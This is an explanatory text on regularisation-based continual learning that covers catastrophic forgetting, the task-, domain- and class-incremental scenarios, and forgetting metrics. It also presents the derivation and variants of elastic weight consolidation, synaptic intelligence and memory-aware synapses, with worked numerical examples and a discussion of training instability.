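# Regularisation-based continual learning: EWC, synaptic intelligence and memory-aware synapses

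## Learning tasks in sequence: the setting and how it is scored

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), synaptic intelligence (SI) and memory-aware synapses (MAS) are methods for training a neural network on several tasks in sequence without erasing what it learned from earlier ones. They belong to continual learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with data arriving in stages. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training measures the network's errors on examples with a loss function and adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Ordinary training uses one shuffled set of examples covering everything the network has to learn. In continual learning, the examples arrive one task at a time, and the first task's data may no longer be available when the second task begins.

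Models may need to learn tasks in sequence because old data can be unavailable. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, give the example of a diagnostic system that one hospital builds on its own patients and another refines on different ones, when the first hospital's records may not leave the premises. Even where the old data survive, reusing them costs money. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, note that companies tend to retrain the entire network from scratch on old and new data together.

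### Catastrophic forgetting

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017), which introduced SI, split it into five tasks: telling 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 from 9. This sequence is now called Split MNIST.

Suppose a network learns to tell 0s from 1s almost perfectly and is then trained on 2s and 3s. The loss now depends only on images of 2s and 3s, so each update adjusts the parameters to fit those images, including many parameters that the network relied on to tell 0s from 1s. When the network is tested on 0s and 1s again, its accuracy may have fallen most of the way to chance. This sharp loss of performance on an earlier task is called catastrophic forgetting.

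Van de Ven and colleagues recount how McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that training simple networks on a new task can severely damage their performance on old ones. This contradicted a 1986 speculation by Hinton and his co-authors that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than anything they knew from human memory. It can happen even when the network has room for both tasks, since the same network can often learn both if training mixes their examples.

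Zenke and colleagues explain this forgetting by looking at how each task's loss depends on the parameters. Training on 0s and 1s ends at a setting where the first task's loss is low. Training on 2s and 3s then lowers the second task's loss and stops at a setting where the first task's loss may be high. Another setting may give a low loss on both tasks, but nothing in plain training steers the parameters towards it. EWC, SI and MAS assume that such a setting exists and that it lies close to the old one in the directions that matter to the old task. They limit changes to the parameters that the first task needs and let the rest move.

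Freezing every parameter after the first task would prevent forgetting completely, but the network could not learn later tasks, such as recognising a 2. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes this problem in both brains and artificial networks. A system needs plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to keep the old, and too much of either undermines the other.

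How strict this trade-off is remains debatable. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mixed English and Spanish text, then trained them further on Spanish with an extra loss term that held their old predictions in place. A model that had seen 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity, and could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. These results suggest that the trade-off is most severe when a network has no spare capacity, or when nothing in the loss represents the old task. Plain training on 2s and 3s fails for the second reason, whatever the size of the network.

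### Task labels and the three scenarios

Two experiments can train a network on the same images in the same order and still differ greatly in difficulty, because they test it differently. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) classifies continual learning problems by whether the network receives the task label, which identifies the task an input comes from, at test time and, if not, whether it must work out the task itself.

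After a network has trained on all five tasks of Split MNIST, how it is tested on a handwritten 2 depends on the scenario. In task-incremental learning, the network receives a label identifying the 2-or-3 task along with the image, so it only has to choose between those two digits. In domain-incremental learning, it receives no task label, and the classes stay the same from task to task while the inputs change. Here, the two classes are the first and second digits of each pair, which amount to even and odd, so 2 is in the same class as 0, 4, 6 and 8. In class-incremental learning, there is again no task label, but each task adds new classes, and the network must choose among all ten digits.

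| Scenario | Task label at test time | Question about the 2 | Function to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | available | 2 or 3? | input and task → class within the task |
| Domain-incremental | absent, and not needed | even or odd? | input → class |
| Class-incremental | absent, and the answer depends on it | which of 0 to 9? | input → task and class within the task |

Learning several musical instruments resembles the task-incremental case, since the player knows which instrument they are playing. Learning to drive in snow after learning in summer is closer to the domain-incremental case.

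A multi-head network is the usual way to use a task label. All tasks share the lower layers, and each task has its own output layer, called a head. For Split MNIST, the network has five heads with two outputs each. The task label selects the head, so random guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Training on 2s and 3s does not change the head that separates 0s from 1s, but it changes the shared layers, so the old head receives inputs that it no longer fits. Most of the forgetting in a multi-head network comes from these changes to the shared layers.

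Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, distinguish "multi-head", which describes a network's architecture, from "task-incremental", which describes the conditions of the test. Much of the literature treats the two as synonyms, but a network can use the task label somewhere other than its output layer, for instance to switch hidden units on and off. "Single-headed" is more ambiguous. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) lists two versions of "single-headed" Split MNIST, one in which the network chooses among ten digits and one in which it chooses between two classes. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which version each experiment used.

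Farquhar and Gal go further and argue that experiments should not assume task labels at test time. With the label, one could keep a separate model for each task and switch between them, so there would be nothing to forget. They seem right that the label makes the problem easier. This is especially damaging for penalties on parameters, which do badly in class-incremental learning because they never train a network to tell apart digits it did not see together. The argument is weaker for someone who has the label and wants to avoid storing a full network per task, since they need to know how much the tasks can share. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019) concede in *A continual learning survey* that the multi-head setting hides the difficulty of the problem, but they use it because it lets them compare existing methods without rebuilding them.

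### What each family of methods keeps

De Lange and colleagues sort methods for reducing forgetting by what they carry over from old tasks. Replay methods keep some of the old images, or train a generative model to imitate them, and mix these into training on the new task, so that a few 0s and 1s appear among the 2s and 3s. Parameter isolation methods reserve separate parameters for each task, either by adding new branches or by storing masks that record which weights belong to which task, and prevent later training from changing them. They usually need the task label at test time to select the right parameters. Regularisation methods keep no old examples and let the whole network change, but add a term to the loss that penalises departures from the old network. To compute this term, EWC, SI and MAS in their most compact forms store two extra numbers per parameter: its old value, called the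 anchor, and its importance, a score for how much the old tasks depend on it.

Comparing families of methods by storage suits a hospital that is not allowed to keep its patients' records, but it suits other users less well. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) argues that in modern systems GPU time is scarce and storage is comparatively plentiful. If so, a method that discards old data to save disk space is saving the wrong resource. This is a serious objection to parameter penalties as a general solution, but it does not apply where privacy or ownership rules out keeping the data.

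### Penalties on outputs and penalties on parameters

Regularisation can penalise changes in the function a network computes or changes in its parameters, and these two forms are easy to confuse.

The best-known penalty on outputs is learning without forgetting (LwF), which Li and Hoiem (2016) designed for multi-head image classifiers. In the digit example, we first run all the images of 2s and 3s through the old network and record the outputs of the 0-or-1 head before any training on the new task. These outputs are meaningless as descriptions of a 2, but they record how the old function behaves. We then add a head for the new task and train it with everything else frozen until it settles. Finally, we train all the parameters together on the ordinary loss for the new labels plus a term that keeps the old head's outputs close to the recorded ones.

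That second term is a distillation loss, which trains one network to imitate another. It softens both sets of probabilities by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling each set to add up to one. Li and Hoiem use T = 2, which turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into roughly 0.91 and 0.09, so that small probabilities count for more. A weight on the term sets the balance between old and new tasks.

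LwF needs no images of 0s or 1s because it uses the images of 2s and 3s instead. If the new images look nothing like the old ones, holding the outputs steady on them may do little for the old task, a weakness Li and Hoiem warn of. Language models offer a way around this problem because they can generate text resembling their own training data. Marek and colleagues apply their penalty on changed predictions to such self-generated text, which makes their method both replay and output regularisation.

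EWC, SI and MAS directly penalise changes to the parameters. During training on 2s and 3s, the penalty grows as each parameter moves away from its anchor, and it grows faster for parameters with high importance. Once the importance scores have been calculated, the penalty needs no old images or substitutes for them, and it takes very little computation. Estimating importance is hard because a parameter's effect on the output depends on the rest of the network. For this reason, van de Ven and colleagues suggest in their 2024 chapter that penalties on outputs may be more effective. EWC, SI and MAS differ mostly in how they estimate importance.

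### Baselines and measures

Nearly every comparison uses two reference points. Fine-tuning, the lower baseline, means training on each new task with no protection for the old ones. Joint training, the upper reference, means training on the data of all tasks at once, which breaks the rules of continual learning. People call these bounds only loosely, because a method with badly chosen settings can score below fine-tuning, and a good one could in principle beat joint training on a particular task.

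To score a method, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the network on every task each time it finishes one, and write the results in a square table. Here is a made-up run of three tasks, with test accuracy in per cent:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | | |
| Task 2 | 90 | 94 | |
| Task 3 | 80 | 91 | 93 |

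Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (80 + 91 + 93) / 3 = 88. Forgetting compares the bottom row with the diagonal, where each task stood when the network had just learned it. Task 1 fell from 95 to 80, a drop of 15 points, and task 2 from 94 to 91, a drop of 3. Task 3 has had no chance to fall, so the mean runs over the two earlier tasks: (15 + 3) / 2 = 9. With R(i, j) for the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and T tasks in all,

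average accuracy = (1/T) Σ R(T, j), summing over j = 1, …, T

forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(j, j) − R(T, j)], summing over j = 1, …, T − 1.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report the second quantity with its sign reversed and call it backward transfer. It is −9 in this run, and a positive value would mean that learning later tasks had improved performance on earlier ones.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, instead measure the drop from the best accuracy the task had reached at any earlier point in the sequence. Their example is a task that scores 0.7 when learned, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as three more tasks follow. It has lost 0.2 since it was learned, but 0.3 from its best. They prefer the larger figure because it includes the first task's gain from learning the second, which later tasks undid. The choice makes no difference in the made-up run above,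 since both earlier tasks were at their best when new. If task 1 had risen to 97 after the second task, forgetting would be 10 measured from the best accuracy and still 9 measured from when the task was learned.

Forgetting measured from the best earlier accuracy is always at least as large as forgetting measured from the accuracy when a task was first learned, so mixing the two conventions across papers can favour methods scored from the accuracy when first learned. The conventions are easy to mix by mistake. For example, De Lange and colleagues cite Chaudhry and colleagues for their measure of forgetting, but define it from the accuracy when first learned. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification* (2026) both present the best-earlier measure alongside backward transfer, which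 shows that both remain in use.

Neither average accuracy nor forgetting is enough alone. A network that scores 0 on the first task and 100 on the second has the same average as one that scores 100 and then 0, although the first network forgot the first task and the second never learned the second task. A rigid network can also show little forgetting because it can't forget tasks it never learned. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore add intransigence, which is the accuracy of a jointly trained reference network on the newest task minus the accuracy of the sequentially trained one. If joint training reached 96 on task 3 in the run above, intransigence would be 3 points. Strengthening a penalty on parameters typically lowers forgetting and raises intransigence, so a forgetting figure is of little use in judging a method without a measure of how well the network learned its new tasks.

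Forgetting figures are also easier to interpret when the network has the task label. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of that scenario, relies mainly on average accuracy because old tasks there become harder as classes accumulate. A network that once chose between 0 and 1 must later choose among ten digits, and some of the fall in accuracy that the measure counts as forgetting comes from the extra options. Accuracy also cannot fall below zero, but *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) finds that when accuracy on a class of images has reached exactly zero, the probabilities the network assigns to the right answer still distinguish mild forgetting from severe.

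## The quadratic penalty, for one old task and for many

EWC, SI and MAS add a term of the same form to the loss. While the network trains on a new task, say the 2s and 3s, it minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Ω_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

θ stands for all the parameters, L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, and the sum runs over every parameter i. The anchor is θ*_i, the importance is Ω_i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the new loss. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC and compared its penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its anchor. The spring's stiffness is λΩ_i, and its pull grows in proportion to the parameter's distance from the anchor. They expect a good solution for the new task to lie close to the old one because a large network has many parameter settings that perform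 equally well.

The factor of one half is a convention that varies between papers. EWC uses λ/2. Zenke and colleagues write SI's penalty as c Σ Ω_i (θ_i − θ*_i)², and *Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017), which introduced MAS, uses a plain λ. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) fits all three methods into one formula without the half. An SI strength of c = 1 therefore gives the same penalty as λ = 2 in the formula above, and copying a strength from one paper into another's code can introduce a factor-of-two error, apart from any real difference between the methods.

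### From Bayes' rule to a spring

Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify the penalty by treating training as a search for the most probable parameters given the data. A prior distribution p(θ) describes which parameter values are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines it with the old task's data, D_old, to give the posterior p(θ | D_old), which is high for settings that fit the old task. When the new data D_new arrive, Bayes' rule applies again, and the old posterior now plays the part of the prior:

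p(θ | D_old, D_new) ∝ p(D_new | θ) · p(θ | D_old)

This step assumes only that the two datasets are independent of each other given the parameters. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and looking for the most probable parameters becomes minimising a loss:

−log p(θ | D_old, D_new) = −log p(D_new | θ) − log p(θ | D_old) + constant

The term −log p(D_new | θ) is the usual classification loss on the new task, summed over its examples. The old data contribute only through −log p(θ | D_old). The argument is exact so far, but for a neural network the posterior p(θ | D_old) is a complicated function of perhaps millions of variables, and nobody can compute it.

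The Laplace approximation replaces it with a quadratic. Training on the old task ended at θ*, which the argument takes to be a minimum of −log p(θ | D_old). Near a minimum, a smooth function looks like a bowl. Its slope there is zero, so the leading term that varies with θ is

½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and measures how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. In terms of probability, the posterior becomes a Gaussian with its peak at θ*, narrow where the curvature is high.

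The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a million parameters give a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per parameter, and so ignores how parameters interact. It also replaces the second derivatives with the Fisher information, which matches the curvature near a good minimum and needs only first derivatives. Since the Fisher information F_i is an average per example and the loss is a sum over N_old examples, the penalty is ½ Σ N_old F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)². Replacing N_old with a free factor λ gives the penalty in the EWC loss.

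Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, repeats this derivation more carefully and keeps the original prior, which EWC drops. The prior adds a small constant to every penalty coefficient, much like ordinary weight decay. Huszár also gives a reason for leaving λ free. With finite data, the Laplace approximation tends to make the posterior too narrow, so the penalties come out too strong by an amount that depends on the sample size.

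The theory suggests a starting value for λ. Most code averages the new loss over N_new examples instead of summing it, and dividing the whole objective by N_new turns λ into N_old/N_new, which is 1 for tasks of equal size. In practice, researchers search for λ, and van de Ven (2025) finds in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that the best value can shift by orders of magnitude depending on how the code computes the Fisher information.

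The derivation assumes that training on the old task reached a minimum. If training stopped early, the slope at θ* is not zero, and the penalty omits the part of the old loss that comes from this slope. A very close fit is also a problem. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) points out that when the network fits the old examples closely, the gradients of the loss on their true labels become tiny. An importance computed from those gradients shrinks too, even though the old behaviour matters as much as before.

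### A worked example with two parameters

Suppose a network has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. Its loss on the old task is ½[10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²], so training on that task ends at (1, 1). Its loss on the new task is ½[(θ₁ − 3)² + (θ₂ − 3)²], which is lowest at (3, 3). The importances are the curvatures of the old loss, 10 for θ₁ and 0.1 for θ₂, so θ₁ is a hundred times more important to the old task than θ₂.

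With λ = 1, each parameter settles at a weighted average of its anchor and the new optimum. The anchor is weighted by the parameter's importance, and the new optimum by the new loss's curvature, which is 1. The important parameter, θ₁, ends at (10 × 1 + 1 × 3)/11 ≈ 1.18, close to its anchor, while θ₂ ends at (0.1 × 1 + 1 × 3)/1.1 ≈ 2.82, close to the new optimum. A uniform penalty with the same mean stiffness, 5.05 on both parameters, leaves both at 1.33.

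| Training on the new task | θ₁ | θ₂ | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before it starts) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 3 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Weighted penalty | 1.18 | 2.82 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Uniform penalty | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.55 | 2.79 |

The uniform penalty does worse than the weighted penalty on both tasks, and changing its stiffness does not fix this. If we stiffen it until the old loss matches the weighted penalty's 0.33, the new loss rises to 3.04. If we loosen it until the new loss matches the weighted penalty's 1.67, the old loss rises to 2.53. The weighted penalty reaches the same point as joint training on both losses because the old loss here is a quadratic without interactions between parameters, which the penalty reproduces exactly.

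Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network. They trained it on permuted MNIST, a sequence of tasks that each shuffle the pixels of every digit image in a different fixed way. A uniform penalty slowed the forgetting of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly, while EWC let it retain the first and learn the second. *Fishers for Free* (2025) reports that weighting the penalty by the Fisher information also worked significantly better than treating all parameters alike on more recent benchmarks.

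This example suits the method better than a real network would. The parameter θ₂ moved 1.82 from its anchor, but the penalty stayed small because the old loss was flat at the anchor. A real loss can be flat at the anchor and steep further out, which the quadratic penalty cannot capture.

### Three tasks, and Huszár's correction

Kirkpatrick and colleagues write that, on a third task, EWC can use either two separate penalties or a single one to keep the parameters close to the solutions of both earlier tasks, since the sum of two quadratics is itself a quadratic. For a long sequence of Atari games, they add a penalty at every task switch, anchored at the current parameters and weighted by the current Fisher information, so each old task keeps its own penalty.

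Huszár argues that keeping a separate quadratic penalty for each old task counts the early tasks more than once. The solution to the second task was trained with a penalty pulling it toward the first task's solution, so it already carries the first task's influence. Another penalty centred on the first solution adds that influence again.

Suppose three tasks share one parameter θ and have the losses ½θ², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)², with optima at 0, 1 and 2. All have curvature 1, so every importance is 1, and we set λ = 1. Joint training would give the mean of the three optima, θ = 1. Training on the first task gives θ = 0. On the second task, the loss pulls θ towards 1 and the penalty pulls it back towards 0, so it settles at 0.5.

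With separate penalties centred at 0 and 0.5, training on the third task ends at (0 + 0.5 + 2)/3 ≈ 0.83. Because the first task also contributed to the 0.5, it gets half of the total weight, which is too much, while the second task gets a sixth and the third gets a third. Merging the two penalties does not help, because their sum is equivalent to a single penalty of strength 2 centred at 0.25, whereas the best setting for the first two tasks was 0.5.

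Huszár instead applies the Laplace approximation afresh after each task. The loss minimised during the second task was the sum of the second task's own loss and the penalty from the first. Its minimum is at 0.5 and its curvature is 1 + 1 = 2. A single spring of stiffness 2 at 0.5 therefore stands for both old tasks, and the third task ends at (2 × 0.5 + 2)/3 = 1.0, the joint optimum. In general, the penalty for task T is

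½ Σ_i (Σ_{t<T} λ_t F_{t,i}) (θ_i − θ*_{T−1,i})²

with importances summed over all earlier tasks and one anchor, at the parameters reached after the latest task. The older anchors can go.

Huszár adds that the bias may never show up in experiments, since tuning a separate λ for each task can compensate for it. In the example, setting λ to 0.5 for the first task's penalty and 1.5 for the second's also brings separate penalties to 1.0. This may explain why the original recipe performed well, but it also means that some of the tuning corrects an error that the single penalty avoids.

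Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) responded to Huszár in *Progress & Compress*, which came from DeepMind, like EWC, and shares three authors with the EWC paper. They adopted the single penalty but noted that Huszár had shown no experiments and that the effect of moving the anchor in a nonlinear network was unclear. Once the anchor moves, nothing holds the parameters near the older solutions, so they expected the network to gradually forget older tasks. They also pointed out that the Fisher information describes the curvature at only one point, so strictly every old task's importance should be recomputed at each new anchor, which would need the old data.

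To test this, they trained a deliberately small network on five permuted MNIST tasks without tuning its settings, to imitate problems on which training never quite converges. Separate penalties kept accuracy on the first task higher, while the single penalty favoured recent tasks. This is consistent with Huszár's prediction that separate penalties favour early tasks. It suggests that someone who cares most about the first task may want this bias, particularly when training is too short for the latest anchor to be a true compromise between tasks.

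Later researchers mostly agree with Huszár. Benzing describes the single-penalty version as theoretically sounder and better performing, and van de Ven uses it throughout. But the older form persists, and *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) defines EWC as a sum of penalties with one anchor per task. A published score for "EWC" can therefore come from either version.

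Huszár still sees a use for separate penalties when a task's data may come back, because one can then remove that task's old penalty and learn the task again. This works if each penalty has a corrected centre, obtained by subtracting the earlier tasks' share from the latest anchor. For the second task in the example, the corrected centre is (2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0)/1 = 1, which is that task's own optimum. With separate penalties, storage again grows with the number of tasks.

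### Online EWC and its decay factor

Schwarz and colleagues wanted to handle returning tasks without that storage, and without needing to know which task had returned. Their method, online EWC, keeps one anchor and one running importance F*, and lets old importance fade by a factor γ below 1. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train on the first task without a penalty. Compute its Fisher information, rescale it to a standard size, and store it as F* along with the parameters θ*.
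2. Train on the next task with the loss L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ γF*_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².
3. Compute and rescale the new task's Fisher information F, then replace F* with γF* + F.
4. Move the anchor θ* to the current parameters and go back to step 2.

The rescaling matters because the raw size of the Fisher information is partly arbitrary. A network that gives near-certain answers on one task tends to have a larger Fisher information there than on a task where it is less certain, so without rescaling, the penalty would protect the first task more for no good reason.

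At every task switch, the decay multiplies all the older importance by γ. In the one-parameter example, γ = 0.5 gives the three tasks weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and training ends at about 1.43 instead of 1.0. Published settings use much slower decay. Schwarz and colleagues used γ = 0.95 on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from fifty alphabets, with each alphabet as a task. By the fiftieth alphabet, the first one's importance has fallen to 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8 per cent, of its original value. The decay also caps the total importance, F*. If every task contributed equally, F* would level off at 1/(1 − γ) = 20 times one task's importance, whereas a plain sum would reach 50 times after the last alphabet and keep growing with further tasks.

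A growing sum of importances makes a network rigid. In the one-parameter example without decay, each new task moves the parameter by 1/t of the distance to its optimum, where t is the number of tasks so far. The tenth task therefore moves it a tenth of the way, which is exactly what a fair compromise between ten tasks requires. *NORACL* (2026) finds the same pattern for EWC in a network of fixed size, where the share of new information that the weights can take in decays as a power law in the number of tasks. But in a real network, the tasks do not all need incompatible values of the same parameter, and a sum that never falls can block changes that would have done the old tasks little harm.

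It is unclear how much the accumulation hurts in practice. Schwarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games in sequence and compared each agent's score on a new game with that of an agent trained only on that game. After one to five earlier games, EWC agents reached 50 to 55 per cent of that score and online EWC agents 49 to 57 per cent. Schwarz and colleagues take this as evidence that accumulated penalties over-constrain the network. But the loss was already that large after one earlier game and barely changed as more games followed, so most of it seems to come from having any strong penalty at all, which a decay factor cannot fix.

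### How SI and MAS carry importance forward

SI and MAS both use the single-anchor form, and both appeared before Huszár's note. During each task, SI tallies how much each parameter's movements lower the loss. At the end of the task, it converts each tally into an importance, adds that to the total Ω, resets the tally and moves the anchor to the current parameters. After training on each task, MAS measures how sensitive the network's output is to each parameter, adds this to the earlier Ω, and also anchors at the latest parameters. Because the measure needs no labels, MAS can keep updating Ω on unlabelled inputs that the network receives in use.

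EWC's importances should be summed across tasks, as Huszár argued, because the curvature of a sum of losses is the sum of their curvatures. This reasoning applies to SI and MAS only to the extent that their scores behave like curvatures. Zenke and colleagues say that their justification for SI covers two tasks and that the case for longer sequences rests on experiments. *Continual Learning by Asymmetric Loss Approximation with Single-Side Overestimation* (2019) analyses longer sequences algebraically and concludes that SI's accumulated importance does not accurately approximate the intended quadratic.

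### What the penalty costs to store

Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, report that the single-anchor forms of EWC and SI each store 2m values for a network with m parameters. At four bytes per value, a network of 10 million parameters needs 80 megabytes for these values, in addition to 40 for the network itself. SI also keeps its tally in memory during training.

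EWC with separate penalties stores another 2m values (two per parameter) for every task. On the fifty Omniglot alphabets, Schwarz and colleagues list 217,000 parameters for fine-tuning, 446,000 for online EWC and 11.1 million for EWC with separate penalties. Online EWC therefore adds about 229,000 values, roughly twice the 114,000 parameters of a network built for a single alphabet. This fits the 2m rule if the penalty leaves out the heads of other alphabets, which later training does not change. Aljundi and colleagues list EWC among the methods with constant memory, which is true only of the version with merged penalties.

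### When the penalty makes training diverge

A stiff enough spring breaks the optimiser. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter against the slope of the loss by a step size η, also called the learning rate. The slope of the penalty is λΩ_i(θ_i − θ*_i), so one step on the penalty alone multiplies a parameter's distance from its anchor by

1 − ηλΩ_i

When the product ηλΩ_i is 0.5, each step halves the parameter's distance from its anchor, and when it is 1, a single step lands on the anchor. Between 1 and 2, the parameter overshoots but still gets closer with each step. Above 2, each step moves it further away. With a step size of 0.1, an importance of 0.5 and λ = 100, the product is 5 and each step multiplies the error by −4. A parameter that starts 0.01 from its anchor is 10.24 away after five steps. The curvature of the new task's loss adds to the product, which slightly lowers the largest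 stable value of ηλΩ_i. If a paper omits the factor of ½ from the penalty, the same three values give a multiplier of −9.

Summing importance over tasks can make a stable step size and λ unstable. Suppose a parameter gains an importance of 0.05 from every task while the step size and λ stay fixed. The product of the three is 0.5 after one task, and training is stable. After four tasks it is 2, and the parameter swings back and forth around its anchor without getting closer. After five it is 2.5, and training diverges.

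The importances are also very uneven. Maltoni and Lomonaco trained an image classifier on CORe50, a dataset of 50 everyday objects, a few classes at a time, and found that a small number of weights had far higher Fisher values than the rest. Those few weights limit how large λ can be, and at that λ the penalty on moderately important weights may be too weak to protect them.

Their remedy has three parts. They replace the sum of Fisher values, which keeps growing, with an average over the batches of classes seen so far. They clip every value above a ceiling, max_F, of 0.001. Finally, they keep λ at or below 1/(η · max_F), so that even the strongest penalty can return a parameter to its anchor in one step but cannot overshoot it. With a step size of 0.01, this allows λ up to 100,000.

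They discuss a drawback of averaging. If a weight matters greatly to one batch and not at all to the others, its importance falls with every new batch. Clipping largely offsets this. A weight that scored 0.01 on the first batch and zero on the next eight would still average about 0.0011 and stay at the ceiling. Clipping discards the differences among the most important weights, but this loses little, because a penalty that returns a weight to its anchor in one step is already as strong as is useful at that step size.

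For SI they use a weighted sum of the importances, capped in the same way. They also train on each later batch for only a few passes, because trying to reach convergence under a strong penalty with a high learning rate can make training diverge. They report that without such changes, EWC and SI either failed to learn consistently across the batches or did too little to prevent forgetting.

Online EWC limits the same growth through its rescaling and decay. Many experiments, including van de Ven's, also train with Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. This prevents a strong penalty from pushing a parameter ever further from its anchor, as can happen with plain gradient descent, though the parameter may still jitter around the anchor.

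## Elastic weight consolidation: importance from the Fisher information

A quadratic penalty works with any set of non-negative importances. EWC uses the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in each parameter. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network on the first task in the usual way.
2. Save a copy of the finished parameters. This frozen copy is the anchor θ*.
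3. Hold the network fixed and pass the first task's training images through it once more. For each image, compute the gradient of the log-probability of a label with respect to every parameter, and square it. The average of these squares over the images is F_i, the importance of parameter i.
4. Add the penalty (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)² to the loss for the second task.
5. Train on the second task with the combined loss.

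After the second task, steps 2 and 3 repeat with that task's images, and the results update the single penalty that Huszár proposed.

Step 3 must happen before the old data become unavailable, so whoever trains the first network must already know that a second task may follow. In a multi-head network, the gradient runs through the head of the task just learned, and the probabilities sum to one over that head's classes only. Step 3 also does not specify which label to use, and published code differs on this more than the papers suggest.

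### Why the Fisher information stands in for curvature

For a classifier, the Fisher information of parameter i is

F_i = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_y p(y|x) · (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

with every quantity taken at the anchor. The outer sum runs over the N training images. The inner sum runs over all classes and weights each one by the probability that the network itself gives it. The true labels do not appear.

Suppose we change one parameter by a small amount δ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions before and after, which measures how much they differ, is then about ½F_iδ² on average, because the Fisher information is the second derivative of that divergence (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, 2019). With λ = 1, EWC's penalty therefore approximates how much the network's predictions on the old images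 have changed, treating each parameter separately.

The Laplace approximation behind EWC asks for the curvature of the old loss, which is a second derivative, whereas the Fisher information contains only first derivatives. The link between them is that probabilities always add up to one. Take a single image, write p for p(y|x), and let primes stand for derivatives with respect to θ_i. Since Σ p = 1 whatever the parameters are, Σ p″ = 0. Ordinary calculus gives (log p)″ = p″/p − (p′/p)². Multiplying by p and summing over the classes leaves

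−Σ p · (log p)″ = Σ p · ((log p)′)²

The right-hand side is the Fisher information for that image. The left-hand side is the curvature of the loss −log p, averaged over labels drawn from the network's own predictions.

This equality holds at any parameter setting, but EWC needs the curvature for the old task's actual labels. Kunstner and colleagues show that the gap between the Fisher and this curvature shrinks as the predictions approach the true labels, and vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) notes that the Fisher is very often identical to the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, an established approximation to the Hessian that treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters.

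Kirkpatrick and colleagues also mention the practical advantage that the Fisher information is never negative. A true second derivative can be negative if training stopped somewhere other than a minimum, and a negative importance would make the penalty fall as the parameter moved away from its anchor.

### Five ways to compute it

Van de Ven compares five versions of step 3. For every image, the exact version computes one gradient per class, squares each gradient, and weights the squares by the network's probabilities. A task with 10,000 images needs 20,000 gradients if it has two classes and a million if it has 100. The second version does the same calculation on 500 randomly chosen images.

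The third version, with sampled labels, uses every image. For each one, it draws a single label at random from the network's predicted probabilities and computes the gradient for that label only. Its average over many draws equals the exact value.

The fourth is the empirical Fisher, which also computes one gradient per image but uses the true label from the training set. Chaudhry and colleagues recommended it for EWC because the exact version takes too much computation and because, at a good optimum, the network's predictions approach the true labels anyway. Kunstner and colleagues reject both arguments. Using a sampled label takes no more computation than using a true one, and the empirical Fisher approaches the real one only if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data for its size. A large network that fits its training set almost perfectly does not meet the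 second condition. Its gradients on the true labels fall towards zero, while the curvature generally does not.

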